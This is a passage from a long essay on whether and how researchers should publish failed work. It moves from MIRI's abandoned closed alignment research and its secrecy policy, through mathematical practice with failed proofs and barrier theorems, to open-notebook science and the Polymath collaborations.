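Soares also gave a different kind of reason for stopping, that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left before AI reached human level. If a promising project needs another 20 years and its leaders expect dangerous AI in ten, they should stop, but somebody who expects it in 40 years might reasonably take over. The update doesn't say how much of the lost hope came from the deadline and how much from problems with the idea. It does say that many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and that some staff were trying to rescue the work while others left. So the project had "failed" in the sense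 that its leaders had stopped betting on it, though nobody claimed to have shown that it couldn't work.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) is briefer still. It reports less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles of attack".

### What outsiders can't judge

Those few sentences are nearly everything MIRI has released about the causes. Outsiders don't know what the team built, which problems it solved, where it got stuck or whether the rescue attempts found anything, so they can't tell whether a new proposal for transparent AI repeats the same mistake. They also can't judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm, or whether it sped up the research as Soares predicted. Clark had hoped for data on the consequences of such a policy, but the policy kept most of that data private.

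Even a reported success is hard to follow up. In 2018 Soares mentioned that while working on the new directions he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is roughly how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The 2020 update doesn't mention it, though it describes several pieces of public research from the same period and warns that MIRI's public work is unrepresentative of the whole.

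MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but the accounts don't show how much went to the failed project. Donors had given more than $6 million by December, so MIRI could survive the loss of donations that Soares feared. About two-thirds of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which had found MIRI's work challenging to assess and had made an earlier grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. The work had therefore been hard to evaluate even when MIRI published it, though a sceptic could at least read a published proof and say what was wrong with it.

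In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had failed and what donors should learn from them. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates don't match those of the project that Soares gave up on in 2020, and the employee didn't say whether it was the same one. The employee's lessons were that projects need an owner with a clear vision, and that small, clear projects work out more often than large, vague ones. The employee apologized that this was "sort of useless".

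The same employee thought readers overestimated how much of MIRI's silence was due to concern about dangerous information. MIRI had adopted closed research because of that concern, but in the employee's view, its main reason for not publishing full lists of projects and budgets was that it wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one. That preference is understandable, but it has nothing to do with protecting the world from a dangerous idea, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

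### Secrecy from the inside

Former staff have described how the secrecy worked, but not the research it protected. Jessica Taylor, who helped try to repair utility indifference, was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalls that managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. This can prevent duplicated work within MIRI if the executive notices the similarity. Since Taylor left in 2017, the secrecy had begun at least a year before MIRI announced it.

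A later MIRI team had somewhat different rules. Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, later joined by others including Jeremy Gillen, worked under Soares's occasional guidance from September 2022. They began with the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Kwa says in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) that they spent most of their time examining problems, finding them intractable or irrelevant, and dropping them after a few days or months.

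Team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the team, but could share their own at their discretion. They struggled to tell the two apart because the project's purpose was to learn how Soares thought. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which, so Kwa felt discouraged from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team. According to Kwa, Soares thought the members would manage without the models if they were good enough, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

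Kwa came to think the team had been too cautious. He would have left earlier if he had heard alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris's criticisms sooner. Kwa doesn't say that secrecy caused this delay, but losing outside criticism was one of the drawbacks Soares had expected from the policy. Gillen, who helped refute the resampling lemma two years later, found the security rules basically reasonable and learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

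Kwa also says that some of the team's work concerned symbolic AI, the once-dominant approach in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning. He had the impression that most such efforts had failed but never had a good idea why, and he admits that the team could have read more. Symbolic AI researchers published plenty, so openness alone doesn't guarantee that later researchers will know why something failed. Somebody has to write down the reasons in a form that newcomers will find, and newcomers have to look for them.

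### The change of mission

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) then reported that the institute was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. In the comments, a MIRI employee said the leadership didn't have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, although the employee was glad it existed. Another commenter helped set up a new organization for former members, but it attracted little money.

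Within four years, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in both of their main research programmes. The closed programme left outsiders only a few paragraphs. The public one left definitions, theorems and lists of open problems, including *Embedded Agency*, and people outside MIRI still work on them. Because they can see this work, they can disagree with the leaders' pessimism about it.

As far as the public record shows, MIRI hasn't filled that gap since. In 2026 it has published items such as a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance, and its Technical Governance Team has studied how to catch illegal training runs during an international pause.

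### Can a failed idea be dangerous?

An idea that fails as safety research can still be dangerous to publish, because it may work for something else. Suppose a team invents a training method meant to produce networks people can read. If the networks turn out unreadable but train in half the time, the method has failed as safety research but would be very useful to anyone building more powerful AI. If the networks are readable but take ten thousand times as long to train, publishing the method looks nearly harmless.

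MIRI's project was probably nearer to the second case. It never aimed to match ordinary machine learning for speed, and Soares said in 2018 that its algorithms wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. But his argument about probability theory didn't depend on MIRI's own method being any good. He worried that the method might suggest related ideas to somebody else, and even a failed method can suggest promising ones.

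*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, which uses examples from biology, lists other ways information can do harm. Information that is harmless today may become dangerous after later advances, as a slow algorithm might on faster computers. Publication can also draw attention to a subject. Others may think an approach is worth a look if they read that able people spent three years on it. MIRI had already taken most of that risk by announcing the general direction of its research in 2018. The list also includes harms of secrecy, such as lost progress and workers who can't see the overall goal.

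The danger of publishing a failure depends partly on why it happened. If MIRI had a good idea but carried it out badly, a full write-up would be riskiest, because a company with more engineers might succeed with the idea. It would also be most useful to a careful team that wanted to try again. If the theory was flawed, explaining the flaw would mainly save people time. Soares didn't know which was true, so he couldn't have known how dangerous a full account would be.

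Kwa thinks that because his team was stuck, their secrets were probably not very dangerous, and after a year without impressive results he worried less about sharing most things. Their lack of progress is some evidence for this, but a large laboratory could use an idea that a small group of junior researchers is stuck on.

Soares's other reasons are weaker once a project is over. Researchers no longer need to avoid being distracted from the work. They might feel watched again if they knew that every failure would eventually be published, but a delay of several years should reduce that feeling. Writing up a failure still takes time, as it does for researchers who don't keep their work secret.

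MIRI's reason for stopping is also in tension with its reason for staying silent. In 2018 Soares argued that the risk of helping AI developers mattered less if human-level AI was close, because new theoretical ideas wouldn't have time to influence it. He then lost hope in the project partly because he thought time was short, a belief that should have made him more willing to publish. On the other hand, AI models have since made abandoned ideas easier to revive. Lorell used them to rescue the natural latents conjecture, and a careless reader could use them to revive an old MIRI sketch.

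The risk of harm is therefore a fair reason to withhold the details of some failed methods, but a poor reason not to say whether the research ended because the theory failed or because money and patience ran out.

### Between silence and full publication

Private circulation is one compromise. Soares wanted to keep the option of sharing particular findings with other closed safety groups, or with groups that took security seriously. Outsiders don't know how often MIRI did so. Private circulation can warn established researchers away from a dead end, but it doesn't help the students Hobson had in mind, who don't yet know anybody to ask.

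MIRI has also delayed publication. It checked that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and Soares's policy allowed for much longer waits. Kwa suggests the reverse, with a team working publicly until its results become impressive and then going private. Most failures would then already be public, since failed projects seldom produce impressive results. This rule assumes that researchers will notice a dangerous result before they publish it, which Soares thought they couldn't reliably do. Kwa answers that a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once.

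A third option is to publish the reason for a failure without the method. The 2020 update did this, but in very little detail. The reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for more useful information about any project too dangerous to describe: how many hours it took, what class of project it was, whether it was still active, and whether it had led to anything. None of this would teach anyone to build an AI. MIRI could also name the obstacle. As an invented example, it might say that every version able to solve harder problems took more steps than a person could follow. The next team would then know what to test first, and MIRI would reveal little about the algorithm.

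When an interviewer asked Gillen how the work had gone, acknowledging that the topics might be confidential, he gave a fuller account of one of his team's attempts. He had wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that point to it. The agent could replace part of the diagram with a more detailed version and, at least sometimes, keep its goal intact.

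Barnett then noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which caused further problems, only some of which the team patched. The attempt produced no insight that was new to other people, but it unintentionally led the team back to the questions about self-trust and mathematical uncertainty that had motivated some of MIRI's published work years earlier. Gillen explains this in two paragraphs.

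## How mathematics treats failed proofs

Gillen described his team's failed model of an agent because an interviewer asked. Mathematicians seldom volunteer such accounts either, but they have a few ways to get something lasting out of a failure. The most useful is to turn it into a theorem.

### The private file

In *Write down what you've done*, part of his career advice for younger mathematicians, Fields medalist Terence Tao recalls learning neat arguments that he couldn't reconstruct six months later. He now sketches any interesting argument, and suggests that others do the same and consider putting the sketches online. For an incomplete argument that you are about to abandon, he suggests only an informal sketch "just for yourself" in case you need it again. *Rationality advice from Terry Tao*, a forum post summarizing several of his essays, includes similar advice from his essay on using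 the wastebasket, which recommends knowing when to start again from scratch but keeping copies of failed attempts.

Even a mathematician who is keen on writing things down doesn't ask people to publish their dead ends. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag describes how this leads others to repeat work. Somebody may spend weeks discovering that a natural strengthening of a theorem is false, find a beautiful counterexample, and leave it out of the paper because the final result doesn't need it. Years later, someone else does the same work. If people search the literature for whether a theorem still holds without one of its assumptions and find nothing, they can't tell whether ten people have tried to find out or nobody has.

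When failed attempts go unpublished, it is sometimes hard to tell how little work a problem has received. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao discusses roughly fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems that people had solved with AI's help. Almost all of them had practically no literature. Tao thinks a few people may have tried them casually and failed without writing anything up. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result.

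According to *A Mathematical Blockchain for Research Credit*, an essay on a Washington University website, mathematicians keep quiet about failed attempts because of how their profession awards credit. People who share one risk criticism, get no credit if it helps somebody else succeed, and may hand a competitor the solution. Danny Calegari, a topologist, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Failure Has Made Mathematics Stronger* (2024) that jobs and recognition are scarce, so nobody wants to look weak. These are two mathematicians' impressions, without figures, but they agree.

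Even willing authors may have trouble remembering how they found a proof. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers complains that papers leave out the failed guesses and the reasons they failed. He is building a collection of proofs that show where each idea came from. He decided against asking mathematicians how they found their proofs, partly because people can forget the origin of an idea within seconds.

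There are some exceptions. *Rejecta Mathematica* was a journal that took only papers other journals had rejected. Its aims included "mapping the blind alleys of science", according to *New Journal for rejected math papers* (2009). But most dead ends never become finished papers that a journal could reject. The Journal of Number Theory's *Common issues in proofs/disproofs of major conjectures* lists mistakes that recur in attempts on famous problems, such as splitting an argument into cases that don't cover every possibility. The list embarrasses nobody, but its general advice covers careless steps rather than particular approaches. Public collaborations such as Polymath also leave their failed attempts on record.

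### Turning a failure into a theorem

In *Publishing negative results*, the blogger ajb remarks that everybody's notebook is full of things that look as if they should work but don't. Nobody wants to publish incorrect results, so ajb suggests developing them into "no-go theorems", which prove that something can't be done.

The diagonal of a square may be one of the oldest examples. A humorous column in CMS Notes guesses that whoever proved that no fraction equals the ratio of diagonal to side began by looking for one. The fraction's square would have to be 2. Squaring 7/5 gives 1.96, 17/12 gives about 2.007, and 41/29 gives about 1.9988. A list of such near misses, however long, can't show whether the next fraction is worth trying.

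A short proof can show that no fraction squares to 2. Suppose a/b is in lowest terms and a² = 2b². Then a is even, so write a = 2c. This gives b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

A barrier result works in a similar way for methods of proof. It is a theorem showing that a whole class of methods cannot solve a given problem, though the problem may remain open. The best-known barriers concern P versus NP, the central question of theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Whether a huge sudoku has a solution is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check. Most computer scientists expect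 that some NP problems are not in P, but the question still appears to be open.

### Two oracles

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. They found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

The first oracle answers any question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. If a problem is in NP for computers with this oracle, an ordinary computer could solve it in modest memory by trying the possible solutions one at a time, reusing the same space, and working out the oracle's answers itself. The oracle can therefore answer the problem directly. A fast program only has to ask it, so P equals NP for computers with this oracle.

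The second oracle holds a secret list of strings of 0s and 1s, and reveals only whether a given string is on it. The problem is to decide whether the list contains any string of length n. This is in NP, because one question is enough to check a proposed string. But there are 2ⁿ strings to search. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576, and a program limited to n³ = 8,000 steps can ask about fewer than 1% of them.

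To make sure that no fast program succeeds, Baker, Gill and Solovay built the list to defeat each one in turn:

1. Take the next fast program, and choose a length n at which it can't ask about every string. Make n longer than any string that has come up so far.
2. Run the program on n, and answer "no" whenever it asks about a new string.
3. If the program decides that the list contains a string of length n, leave all such strings off the list. If it decides that there are none, add one that it never asked about.

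The program is wrong in both cases. Adding the string doesn't affect its run, because it never queried that string, and later steps involve only longer strings. Every fast program therefore fails at some length, so P differs from NP relative to this oracle.

An argument relativizes if it still works when every computer in it has the same oracle. Many standard arguments do. For example, some have one program simulate another step by step, and if the simulated program consults an oracle, the simulator can consult it too. But a relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also have to hold with the first oracle, where they are equal, and a relativizing proof that they are equal would have to hold with the second, where they differ. So no relativizing argument can settle whether P equals NP.

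### Two later barriers

Many researchers then tried to separate P from NP by showing that some problem in NP needs enormous circuits. They usually looked for a property that marks a function as hard to compute. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called a proof that uses such a property "natural" if the property is quick to test from a full table of the function's values, holds for a good share of random functions, and never holds for a function with a small circuit.

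Such a test would be a powerful code-breaking tool. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but should be indistinguishable from random functions. The test would tell the two apart. So if sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, as most experts believe, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs enormous circuits.

The third barrier concerns arithmetization, a technique that had overcome the first. Arithmetization turns a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. A program can then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson gave some of the computers a stronger oracle that also answers questions about a polynomial version of its list. They showed that the main results from arithmetization still hold after this change, but that the answer to P versus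 NP again depends on the oracle. They called the new barrier algebrization.

### What a barrier saves

The relativization barrier is easier to apply than a list of a hundred failed proofs. Somebody with a new idea only has to check whether their argument would still work if every computer had an oracle. With the list, they would have to judge whether the idea is really different from all hundred attempts, the kind of judgment some entrants to ARC's ELK contest found hard. The barrier also covers attempts that nobody has made yet, and it shows that a cleverer author could not have made the same kind of argument work.

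Researchers can still get round a barrier. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published an oracle with which a certain kind of interactive proof, a conversation between a powerful prover and a sceptical checker, can't always establish that a formula has no solution. Their result meant that no relativizing argument could show that this kind of proof can always do so without an oracle. Within about two years, Fortnow and three other colleagues used arithmetization to prove that it can.

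Most failed attempts will never become barriers, because someone has to find a feature that a whole class of them shares and then prove that no attempt with that feature can succeed. A record of failures might help, but successful proofs can also reveal such a feature. Razborov and Rudich, for example, looked at successful proofs about weaker circuits and noticed that they were all natural.

### Kempe's mistake

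A failed proof can also be worth publishing when it doesn't lead to a barrier. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that turned out to be wrong, but much of it was still usable.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, assumed he could colour the rest with four colours, and tried to put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If it had four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it, he started from the red neighbour and collected every country he could reach by crossing only red and blue ones. If this chain didn't reach the blue neighbour, he swapped red and blue throughout it. The red neighbour turned blue, so the missing country could be red.

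If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it forms a ring with the missing country. The green neighbour is on one side of the ring and the yellow one on the other, so no chain of green and yellow countries can connect them. You can then swap green and yellow in the chain that starts from the green neighbour, which makes green available for the missing country.

When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps at once, but he showed only that each was safe by itself. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map in which the two swaps interfere. One turns a green country blue and the other turns a yellow country next to it blue, so the two countries end up the same colour.

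Heawood's map can be coloured with four colours in another way, so he had refuted only Kempe's proof. He also used Kempe's chains to prove the weaker result that five colours always suffice, because with a fifth colour the proof needs only one swap at a time. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they followed Kempe's general plan. They replaced his few cases with well over a thousand and used a computer to check them, partly by swapping colours along chains.

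Heawood could reuse so much of Kempe's proof because Kempe had published every step. Yet the mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. Calegari told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians check a proof less carefully when it confirms what they already expect. Henri Dulac's 1923 solution to a problem about curves, for example, stood for about 60 years before Yulij Ilyashenko found that it was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell's resampling lemma lasted only about eight weeks, because two readers happened to be trying to improve its constant.

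### Claims that keep other people out

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn worried more about claims that never came with a full proof than about straightforward mistakes like Kempe's. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem and gives only hints of the proof, other people can't tell which parts are reliable. They also have little reason to find out, since mathematicians don't give credit twice for the same result, and whoever does the hard work is seen as only "filling in the details". Jaffe and Quinn thought this could produce a dead area, where nobody works out which claims are reliable and nobody can build on them.

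Jaffe had seen something like this happen. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a proof that phase transitions, abrupt changes like water freezing, occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues returned to the problem only after two years with no sign of the proof. They eventually found two proofs, and a couple of years later Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

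Jaffe and Quinn were willing to allow speculation if authors labeled it, by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", preferably with a warning in the title so it would show up in citations. They also wanted authors to leave a major share of the credit for whoever proved the result.

One of their examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of a large family of three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that he had never fully published the proof, and that for many researchers the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he had proved the theorem and checked it thoroughly, but that most topologists were unfamiliar with the ideas. He had sent notes to about 1,200 people, and some seminars spent three weeks working out a single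 section.

Thurston also described an earlier experience that had made him doubt the value of simply proving theorems. As a young man he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones properly. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

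Many interesting questions remained, and Thurston thought many of them were probably approachable. He thought people left partly because his papers relied on background that few readers shared, which made the field hard to enter. He also thought people wanted to understand the subject and earn credit for theorems of their own, whereas he had assumed they just wanted answers.

Both sides argued from personal experience. Jaffe had lost time to an empty announcement, and Thurston was defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this context. Neither side counted how many fields had suffered in this way, but their stories suggest that mathematicians may abandon an area because someone else has claimed the credit, with or without a proof. If so, an honest report of a failed attempt should put people off less than an announcement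 of success, because it leaves the theorem for someone else to prove.

People also leave a subject for reasons unrelated to whether any work remains. Calegari spent five or six years on stable commutator length, proved theorems he was proud of and wrote a book. Hardly anyone built on his work, and he gave the subject up because he was lonely. He has recently gone back to it. If he hadn't explained this, an outsider might have assumed he had run out of ideas, just as outsiders have to guess why MIRI stopped.

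According to Calegari, Thurston thought many times that he had proved certain geometric structures impossible, until another mathematician showed they could exist. Working out why those proofs had failed helped lead Thurston to the geometrization conjecture.

Mathematicians can manage with poor records partly because they talk to each other. As a graduate student, Thurston found that experts in his area knew some published theorems were false, and he could ask them which results to trust. Theoretical alignment researchers rely on conversation too, but they have fewer experts to ask, and for several years many of those at MIRI weren't free to answer.

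### Counterexamples that change the definition

In all of these cases, mathematicians agreed on what they were trying to prove. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a case where they didn't. His *Proofs and Refutations* is mostly a conversation between a teacher and a class about Euler's formula, which says that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces,

V − E + F = 2,

where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

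The class considers several responses. One is to change the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another is to restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safe, but it excludes many other solids for which the formula is true.

Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube. The teacher's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, because its inner surface is a separate piece. The class then adds a condition to the theorem, that the polyhedron can be stretched flat in this way. This gives them a new concept, the simple polyhedron, which they wouldn't have thought of without both the proof and the counterexample.

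*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) distinguishes global counterexamples, which refute the conjecture, from local ones, which refute only a step in the proof. The hollow cube is a global counterexample, while Heawood's map was local. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample to the resampling lemma was also local, since the main conjecture about natural latents turned out to be true. An author who publishes a failure should say which kind it is, because readers who mistake a local counterexample for a global one may give up on a true statement.

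Definitions in agent foundations change in much the same way, but usually there is no proof in which to look for the broken step, so the next definition is largely a guess. Ruling out Filan's bottle cap for being too simple would be monster-barring, and the definition would still admit his other counterexample, the liver. The natural latents work is closer to Lakatos's ideal, because the researchers had a false step to examine when they replaced the lemma.

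Mathematicians can also usually settle disputes about a proof. Kempe and Heawood meant the same thing by colouring a map, so one drawing was enough to show that Kempe's proof failed. Filan's Go example couldn't settle his dispute with the commenter who objected, because they disagreed about what optimization should mean, and no calculation can decide that.

Barriers are weaker in alignment research for the same reason. Nobody can get around Baker, Gill and Solovay's theorem by redefining NP, because NP is what people want to know about. The impossibility theorem about the five corrigibility desiderata is easier to get around, because the desiderata were only an attempt to describe a safe response to a shutdown button, and Goldstein and Robinson had already dropped one. The theorem can save people from trying to satisfy all five desiderata, but it doesn't establish that those were the right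 ones to choose.

Alignment researchers who adopted Jaffe and Quinn's labels would therefore have to mark definitions they don't yet trust as well as statements they haven't proved.

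## Open notebooks, public collaboration and alignment forums

Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label unfinished work before publishing it. Some researchers publish their unfinished work the day they do it, including the failures. This saves most of the work of writing a failure up, because the author was taking notes anyway. But readers have to sort the useful parts from the rest, and many of these records may have hardly any readers.

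### A chemist's notebook

Jean-Claude Bradley, a chemist at Drexel University, posted his daily laboratory work on a blog called Useful Chemistry. In September 2006 he named the practice open notebook science. His definition, which Trial and Error quotes, requires a laboratory notebook that anyone can read and that ordinary search engines can find. The notebook must contain everything the researchers used to reach their conclusions, or as Bradley put it, "no insider information".

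A notebook that meets this standard leaves no results unpublished. If a chemist gets the right product on the sixth attempt, a paper would probably describe only that attempt, but the notebook also includes the five that failed, with their solvents and quantities.

According to the interview *doing science publicly* (2008), Bradley's notebook soon attracted a lot of feedback and then some excellent collaborators. As the work became more complicated, Bradley added separate blogs for molecules and experiments, and eventually decided that a wiki would be better. A wiki can give each experiment its own page, whereas new posts on a blog push older experiments out of view.

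The best-documented reuse came from a side problem, the lack of solubility data. Bradley's group mixed four reactants in a solvent and hoped the product would precipitate, or fall out of the liquid as a solid, which made it much easier to isolate. The product precipitated only if it dissolved poorly in that solvent. Bradley told Information Today that very little solubility data existed, even in journals that charge for access, so his group measured solubilities itself and published them. In 2008 it opened the work to others as a challenge with monthly awards for students. By February 2014 the challenge had produced more than 7,600 measurements, which the organizers wanted to use in models for choosing solvents.

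Someone who knows nothing about the project can use a solubility measurement, even if the reaction failed. A page of failed algebra is harder to reuse, because the reader first has to understand what the author was trying to do.

### Mathematicians' notebooks

Dror Bar-Natan of the University of Toronto has posted most of his raw research work, including handwritten notes and many computer programs, in *AcademicPensieve* since February 2008. He was still updating it in 2026. Most of its 239 folders are named after a month, and others are for projects, people and talks. One is called "Private", so he presumably doesn't publish everything.

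Such a notebook takes its author little effort, but anyone who wants to know whether Bar-Natan has tried a particular approach has to guess the right project or month and then read his notes. The index doesn't show who reads them or what anyone has reused. His son Assaf keeps a public log for a different reason. He writes in *Assaf's Math Logs* that taxpayers help pay for his research and deserve to know what he does all day, and a log can serve that purpose even if no other mathematician ever uses it.

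Gowers has published something closer to a running argument on his blog, in the posts collected under *Archive for the ‘complexity’ Category*. In the summer of 2013 he decided to spend an hour or two on P versus NP, and he was still thinking about it three months later. The posts explain an idea for getting past Razborov and Rudich's natural proofs barrier by imitating a theorem about infinite games.

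In these games, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set they agreed on beforehand. Donald Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set is a Borel set, which covers nearly every set mathematicians normally meet. His proof converts a complicated game into a simpler one with bigger moves, where the winner is clear after finitely many turns. A winning strategy for the simpler game then gives one for the original.

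Gowers looked for a finite version, using strings of n bits instead of infinite sequences. He hoped that sets of strings a computer can recognize quickly would lift to very simple sets in a space that wasn't much larger, and that some set from an NP problem would not. Lifting would then separate easy problems from hard ones.

In November 2013 he invited others to join in, but warned that the difficulties he had met might rule out the whole approach. He thought a reasonably general failure could still be worth publishing as a new barrier, though a less fundamental one than the three that complexity theorists already had.

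By January 2014 Gowers had been thinking about other things for a few weeks. He planned a post saying that the project had basically failed, because he preferred closing it publicly to leaving it unresolved, but other work kept him from writing it. That same evening the mathematician Pavel Pudlák emailed him an observation. At least for the kind of lifting Gowers was then using, every set of strings, however complicated, lifts to a very simple set in a space that isn't much larger. So that kind of lifting can't be used to distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

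The observation was easy to understand, but Gowers thought he might have taken a long time to find it alone, or never found it. Publishing the attempt therefore saved a good deal of time, mostly for Gowers. The posts may also have kept someone else from trying the same idea, but that person would have had no reason to report it.

### The Polymath rules

The project that Pudlák helped to end was the ninth in Polymath, a series Gowers started on his blog in January 2009. In a Nature article quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen describe Polymath as a fully open collaboration inspired by Linux and Wikipedia. Anyone could follow the work and contribute.

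The first problem was about a version of noughts and crosses. On an ordinary board, you can mark six of the nine squares without completing a row, a column or the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies that on a board with enough dimensions, you can't avoid completing a line even if you mark only 1% of the squares. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced methods from another field. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, Gowers asked for either a more elementary proof of a special case or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to work.

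Gowers asked people not to go off and calculate on paper, because he wanted everyone to show their thinking. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, which grew out of the first project, allow thoughts to be tentative, incomplete or wrong. They point out that progress often starts with eliminating plausible approaches, and that the reason one fails can suggest the right one. Ideally, a comment contains a single new insight, such as a specific difficulty with an approach. Under the rules, anyone who plans to work offline for a long time should tell the others, and report back even if they get nowhere.

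Gowers told Scientific American, for its article *Problem Solved, LOL*, that mathematicians often spend weeks or months on dead ends, and that a line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert may look obviously fruitless to another. Working in public can let the second expert see the reasoning early, so that the first can stop pursuing it.

After six weeks, Gowers announced that the group had a convincing outline of a proof. The outline had taken more than a thousand mathematical comments, and writing it up took closer to six months. Nielsen counted 23 people who had made notable contributions and wondered whether that was "massive" collaboration. Scientific American expressed more disappointment, because six professional mathematicians had done most of the work. In *The polymath project* (2011), Cranshaw and Kittur also found that a few people wrote most of the content, but that nearly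 everyone who took part contributed something influential.

### What happened to a stalled project

In June 2012 a Polymath project began working on the hot spots conjecture for acute triangles. Under the conjecture, if a flat, fully insulated metal triangle starts out hotter in some places than others, its hottest point will end up on the edge as the heat evens out.

Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, a collection of participants' recollections, lists this project among several that began well but stalled when their first ideas met obstacles that seemed insurmountable and too few people were still paying attention. The mathematician Siudeja later included some of the ideas about triangles, with permission, in a separate paper. So someone new to the problem can find the unfinished attempt, and at least one person has built on it.

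Another project looked for a fast method of finding large primes that didn't rely on chance. It never beat the best existing method, but its members published a modest partial result. Mathematicians also used the Polymath wiki to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P and NP differ, and reached a strong consensus that its errors were unlikely to be fixable. That probably saved many others from checking it separately.

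### Being wrong in public

Most of the recollections concern the eighth project, which was a success. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. The project reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard then reached 600 by a different method and joined the project, and together they reduced the bound to 246.

The group also tried to find the smallest gap they could prove by assuming a powerful unproved conjecture. Maynard had reached 12. To beat that, they needed a measure of their method's efficiency to exceed 2, and they had already shown that Maynard's unmodified method couldn't do this. Successive improvements raised the measure to 1.845, 1.937 and 1.951. After several frustrating weeks, they found a way to relax one of the method's restrictions and reached 2.018. This reduced the gap to 8, though it required a stronger conjecture. Their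 negative result about Maynard's method was a small barrier, and it was useful because it showed that they needed to change the method instead of tuning it.

A single comment could have the same effect. Pace Nielsen, then an untenured assistant professor, realized one morning that a construction the group was attempting would contradict a known limit on this type of method. He posted the thought, and more experienced members worked it out formally. Maynard posted several ideas he hadn't fully thought through. Some were "rather stupid in hindsight", but he believed others were more useful than a finished idea would have been a few days later.

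Participants found this uncomfortable. Gergely Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality before discovering that it was false. He says he doesn't regret it, because the record honestly reflects how mathematicians work. Andrew Sutherland sometimes wished he could retract an obvious mistake. Pace Nielsen hadn't realized how many people were reading, so he was surprised when many colleagues told him they were impressed with his bravery.

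These recollections come from people who stayed in a successful project, most of whom held university positions, so they leave out anyone who was put off by the audience. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the posts with his classmates, suspected that many other students had also read them but kept quiet because they had nothing to contribute.

Pace Nielsen and Maynard both knew that a hiring or tenure committee might give them little credit for the work. In a later comment on the polymath blog, a supervisor hesitated to let a PhD student take part, because two people had used another project's discussion in their own paper. Tao replied that public timestamps at least show who had an idea first, which no one can prove after a conversation at a workshop. But the timestamps help a student only if an employer is willing to look at them.

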